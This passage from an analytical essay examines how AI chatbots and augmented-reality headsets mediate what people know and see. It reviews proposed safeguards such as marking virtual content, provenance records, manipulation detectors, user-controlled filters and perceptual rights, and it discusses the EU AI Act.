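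Survey figures on chatbots are also easy to misread. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 4% of people in 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, only 9% of whom use chatbots for news, though The Decoder took it to mean that almost nobody clicks. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

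These users also click for different reasons. Wanting more detail is still the most common, at 51%, but The Decoder's figures show that 44% click to verify facts and 43% to check the source. Both shares are larger than among people who come from search or social media. People who get news from chatbots tend to be unusually interested in news, so they may be more careful than the much larger group who come across AI summaries while searching for something else.

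Reliability doesn't seem to be what draws most people to AI. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on the institute's latest survey, in nine countries. Asked why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources. Yet 75% of those who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. These replies are compatible, because people can trust a source without thinking it is the best available. But people who use AI to save time are unlikely to spend much time checking its answers.

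A third of people who use chatbots for news say they ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. That may help a reader judge an unfamiliar website, but she needs to look elsewhere to check whether the chatbot's own summary is right.

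## Safeguards and the evidence for them

A reader who doubts an AI summary can check other sources, but the shopper whose headset hides a recall notice doesn't know there is anything to check. Most proposals for protecting people like her would tell them when something has been edited, let them check the edit, or give them control over the filter. Others would limit how companies and other people can change what someone sees. Few of the proposals include a test with the people who would use them.

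| Safeguard | What it would provide | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on virtual objects | Awareness | Proposed; 18 of 26 people in one headset experiment favored marks that vary with the situation |
| Provenance records | Awareness and a way to check | Proposed |
| A button that hides all overlays | A way to check | Proposed |
| Links to sources | A way to check | Already common, but people open few of them |
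| Automatic detectors | A way to check | Tested on recorded scenes, not on people wearing headsets |
| Filters that users set and inspect | Control | Users of one prototype felt calmer and more focused; the inspection controls are only proposed |
| Decision aids that warn of likely errors | Awareness | Proposed |
| Perceptual rights | Limits on others | Proposed |

### Marking what is virtual

The Glasgow recommendations came out of two years of workshops among academics, companies and regulators. In *Policy and Practice Recommendations for Augmented and Mixed Reality*, Colburn, Macpherson and colleagues ask developers to make virtual objects reliably distinguishable from real ones instead of trying to blend them in. They propose building this marking into firmware, the basic software that runs beneath the apps, so that wearers could switch it off for a game or an artwork but app developers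 could not. Wearers could also find out who curated the virtual content they see and look at the profile that determined it.

A rule against virtual objects that look real would limit the autonomy of people who want them for art or training. Letting users switch off the marks that identify objects as virtual addresses this objection. Colburn and colleagues did not test any marks, and they list when and how to indicate that an object is virtual as a question for future research.

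A more common objection is that permanent labels spoil the experience and tire people out. Wang and colleagues, who disguised a trash bin as a flower pot, suggest tagging every object with its origin but varying how much of the tag the wearer sees. The boundary between real and virtual objects would be clear at work and looser in entertainment, and a virtual object near a hazard might shimmer. Most of their participants liked the idea, but that is weak evidence that the marks would have stopped them from being fooled.

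Another way to reduce the burden is to explain things only on request. *Self++* cites design guidance that makes this the default in AR because wearers have little attention to spare. The guidance reserves automatic explanations for cases such as when the wearer is surprised or the model is uncertain. Explaining on request works when the shopper wonders about the source of a floating label, but it doesn't help with the hidden poster because she has no reason to ask about it.

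Even when people notice a mark, it may not keep the marked content from influencing them. Headset users walked around obstacles they knew were virtual, and warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't stop it from shifting people's opinions.

Marchal and colleagues point out that "made with AI" labels also miss content that nobody tagged, and that a real photograph can mislead when someone takes it out of context. Many AI edits are harmless, such as removing the background from a picture. Marchal and colleagues therefore want provenance records, which are cryptographically signed histories of who made a piece of content, with which tools and on whose authority. Under their proposal, an AI system that passes information to another would also log which sources it used and how it weighted them.

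Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that such records could expose authors to surveillance. The records also need to show how content was selected. A signed history of the four favorable kettle reviews could be completely accurate and still leave the shopper overconfident, unless it included the rule used to pick those four out of ten.

### Returning to the plain view

In a demonstration at a 2025 conference, people viewed a miniature city through a Meta Quest 3 while steering a toy car. The headset relabeled a hospital as a hotel and added a stop sign where none belonged. According to heise's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality*, two of the three people in one trial went off course without noticing. The article raises the idea of a "reality button" that would hide all overlays at once, and Wang and colleagues propose a similar mode that bypasses what apps have drawn.

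If the shopper pressed such a button in front of the wall, the poster would reappear. She would not have to work out which parts of the view were false, a task that people in earlier experiments found tiring or impossible. But she would still be looking at camera video on the manufacturer's screen. Although the button protects her from a dishonest app, a dishonest manufacturer could keep the poster hidden even in the supposedly unedited view, and she could rule that out only by taking the headset off.

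She also has to press the button. Links in AI Overviews give people a similar way to check text, but people seldom open them. Pressing a button takes less time than reading a web page, so people might do it more often, perhaps as a habit before they pay for something or cross a road. The proposal alone doesn't show whether they would.

### A detector for altered views

A detector could check for manipulation without waiting for the user to become suspicious. Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, built one that compares the camera's view of the real scene with the same scene after virtual content is added. Text-recognition software first reads the words in both images. A vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, then receives the images and the words. It must describe the real scene and the added content,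 consider whether the addition changes the scene's meaning, and then answer yes or no to whether it could mislead or harm someone.

The test set contained 452 pairs of short videos. In 241 pairs, the virtual content was manipulative, such as changing exit 3 to exit 8 or covering the number on a speed-limit sign. In the other 211, it was harmless, such as a virtual plant. Using GPT-4o, the detector judged 88.94% of all pairs correctly. heise reports this figure as the share of manipulations caught, but it also reflects how often the detector wrongly flagged harmless content. The share of manipulations caught was almost the same, at 215 of 241.

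The number of false alarms depended heavily on what the researchers told the model about users.

| What the model was told | Manipulations caught, out of 241 | False alarms, out of 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Users are not easily fooled | 215 | 24 |
| Nothing about how easily users are fooled | 212 | 41 |
| Users are easily fooled | 228 | 125 |

The most cautious version caught 13 more manipulations than the standard one but also raised 101 more false alarms. The standard version's instructions to the model also included the claim that obvious virtual content wouldn't affect users, which is hard to reconcile with the people who walked around virtual boxes.

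False alarms would matter more in daily life than in the test, where over half of the scenes were manipulative. If one overlay in 1,000 were manipulative, a wearer who saw 10,000 overlays would see 10 manipulative ones. At the standard version's rates, the detector would catch about 9 of them and raise about 1,100 false alarms. Fewer than one warning in 100 would be real, and most people would soon ignore the warnings.

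Unlike marks on virtual objects, the detector can reveal that something is missing, because it receives the real scene as well as the altered one. It correctly judged 86% of the pairs in the hidden-words category and 92% in the hidden-symbols category. A recall notice is mostly words, so this kind of tool might alert the shopper to a hidden one.

The detector took about seven seconds to answer, both in the main test and in 30 trials on a phone. That is fast enough for someone choosing a kettle but too slow for a driver. The study's 26 participants only confirmed the labels on the videos, and they saw the real and altered versions together. Xiu and Gorlatova have not shown that the detector helps someone who sees only the altered view.

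Detection is harder without access to the real scene. Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, tested whether 11 models could find virtual items that contradict each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside the words "Restroom is on the right". Half of the 312 videos contained a contradiction, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 did best at 88% but took 19 seconds, while GPT-4o reached 85% in about 7 seconds when given three frames of each video. The newer models that have since replaced these may be faster and more accurate. The method's main limitation would remain, however, because virtual items can agree with each other and all be false. If a voice and a virtual label both give a kettle's capacity as two liters, the method will find no contradiction even if that figure is wrong.

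Critics can object that a detector is one more mediator to trust, and they have a point when the same company makes the headset and the detector. Xiu and colleagues assume that the operating system and the cloud service are trustworthy, so their method addresses rogue apps but not a manufacturer that hides things itself. A detector from a separate company would be more useful, though the wearer would have to let that company see what she sees.

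A detector that checks an AI-edited view for manipulation doesn't need as much trust as the view itself. If it raises an alarm, a shopper can take off her headset and look. Testers can also measure how often the detector misses an edit. The greater risk is that the shopper will take the lack of an alarm as proof that nothing was edited. Any manipulation the detector misses will then be more convincing than it would have been without a detector.

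### Filters that users set and inspect

*Self++* uses the phrase "negotiability of reality" for a wearer's power to decide what a device may filter and to change her mind later. The paper recommends that she be able to inspect, override and reverse a filter at any time, with a simple control that shows what it removed. This goes further than the general disclosure the paper also recommends.

The paper presents its design claims as hypotheses for others to test, but it does cite Ad-Blocked Reality, a prototype that covers billboards. Its users reported more focus and calm, though the research also raised the concern that it might remove something relevant. In another cited experiment, on construction assembly with AR, giving people less control reduced their workload but made them feel less autonomous. Some people will reasonably prefer the lighter workload, so a control panel with dozens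 of settings is not obviously better for them.

*Self++* also suggests how researchers could test such controls. They could ask users what the system influenced and why, then check whether users can find and use the undo control. They could also compare people who received a nudge with people who didn't, which is a better test than a satisfaction survey. If the nudge improved the results but people no longer regarded the choices as their own, it would have failed to support their autonomy.

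The main objection to user control is that people may use it to see only what they like. The Glasgow report warns of AR that hides whatever clashes with a user's politics. O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting People, Places & Media*, imagine rival election campaigns that each offer supporters virtual content to overlay on the world. Supporters would install it willingly, so requiring consent would not solve the problem.

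Handing control to the company wouldn't solve the problem either, because the company might filter just as narrowly for its own reasons. Marchal and colleagues suggest a compromise for AI systems that answer questions. The system would refuse a small set of dangerous requests, add context from outside the user's viewpoint by default, and otherwise leave the user in control. A similar default for AR could show the shopper a weekly list of what her filter had hidden. That would help people curious about what they are missing, but someone who wants a one-sided view could ignore the list.

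### Decision aids that supply defeaters

AI systems often fail without any obvious sign, unlike a shovel that is visibly broken or a scan spoiled by a patient's breathing, which radiologists learn to recognize. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Sarah Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that people who can't tell when a system is failing can't tell whether relying on it serves their own goals. They propose designing decision aids that supply defeaters (reasons to doubt the output) when the system may be wrong.

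One kind of warning would appear when a case differs a lot from the system's training data, because AI systems tend to be less reliable on such cases. Another would supply facts that the system doesn't take into account. NarxCare, for instance, estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted, and its score can include painkillers the patient bought for a pet. If a second program flagged prescriptions from vets, a doctor would have a specific reason to set the score aside. A summary of a kettle's reviews might similarly warn that the manufacturer changed the lid after most of the reviews appeared.

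Buijsman and colleagues prefer such warnings to current methods for explaining AI output, because experiments found that the explanations didn't help people reject wrong answers or accept right ones. They concede that evidence for their proposal is "still wanting". It may work better than the general warnings in the writing experiment, because a shopper who sees a defeater about the lid knows what to check, which "this assistant may be biased" leaves unclear. But the proposal works only for failures designers can anticipate, and a company has little incentive to warn customers about the influence of its advertisers.

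Changing how people and AI divide the work may be safer than adding warnings. Buijsman and colleagues cite a breast-screening study in which one radiologist and one AI system examined scans independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. This detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists. The study measured medical results, not autonomy, but the radiologist formed a judgment before the AI could influence it. The shopper could do the same by inspecting a kettle before asking for the summary.

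Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, also wants people to keep making their own judgments. He objects to AI that steers people toward good choices through defaults and framing, which he fears would become "autocomplete for life", and prefers AI that asks Socratic questions. For example, the glasses might ask the shopper whether she cares more about speed or durability, rather than enlarging the label on one kettle. The choice of question still directs her attention, so this reduces the system's influence without eliminating it.

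### What would make an AI system a trustworthy source

The most ambitious of these proposals, by Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, concerns AI systems that gather and pass on knowledge with little supervision. They want such systems to be competent, honest and open to correction, and to be tested continually as the world changes. A system that learns there is a new pope, for example, should also update its account of the Catholic Church's views. Systems should also be able to judge how far to trust other AI systems, because an error may pass through several of them before it reaches a person.

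They also want libraries, universities and cultural institutions to maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections that people have vetted. Readers could then check an AI answer without asking another AI. The idea addresses the worry that AI summaries will take away the visits that pay for good sources, though somebody would still have to fund the collections.

No experiment supports the framework, and one of its requirements could backfire. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people either ignored complex explanations or trusted a system more just because it offered an explanation. They suggest short answers with the evidence available underneath. That would give people less to read, but it relies on their being willing to click, and few readers of AI Overviews are.

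### Rights over what people perceive

Technical safeguards depend on companies choosing to install them. O'Hagan and colleagues argue that augmented reality may require new human rights. *Perceptual autonomy* would be a right to control who can alter what you perceive. *Perceptual agency* concerns which people, places and objects you may alter in your own view. They also call for debate on when manipulating perception is permissible and on *perceptual integrity*, which involves weighing trust in what we see against other people's freedom of expression.

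These claims can conflict. Suppose a football fan wears a virtual rainbow to show support for gay rights, and a man nearby sets his headset to hide it. He is controlling his own perception but cutting off her message. O'Hagan and colleagues suggest that some virtual content might have to count as real, so that nobody could remove it. The same reasoning could apply to physical safety notices. If no filter could hide a recall notice, the shopper would lose a little control over her view and gain information she would almost certainly want. It would be much harder to agree on a list of protected content that included political messages.

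O'Hagan and colleagues consider two objections to creating new rights. Existing rights might be enough if courts interpreted them properly, and technical limits on devices might prevent the harm. They reply that legislation tends to arrive late and punish harm after it happens, as it did when people used phone cameras to take pictures up women's skirts. They add that technical limits often block good uses along with bad ones. Cutting off a headset's camera, for example, would stop the headset from outlining curbs for someone with poor sight. These replies support acting early, but they don't establish that new human rights would work better than ordinary consumer law.

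### What the law covers

In 2023, O'Hagan and colleagues thought that the European Union's planned ban on manipulative AI would not account for augmented reality that deceives people openly or with their consent. Article 5(1)(a) of the final AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does cover some altered perception. It has applied since February 2025 and bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. Recital 29 mentions that virtual reality could make such manipulation easier.

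The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Hiding a recall notice for a kettle that spills boiling water might be banned. A system that hides a competitor's poster so that a shopper pays a few dollars more probably would not be, although it interferes with her beliefs in the same way.

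Article 50 of the Act covers disclosure and, in the original text, applies from August 2026. Providers of AI systems that generate images, video, audio or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, with exceptions such as standard editing. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose them, and the definition includes manipulated video of places and objects that would falsely appear authentic. A generated stretch of bare wall arguably fits that definition. But the duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as the shopper does when she wears her own headset. The provider's mark is for software to read, and the Act gives her no general right to see a list of what her headset has removed.
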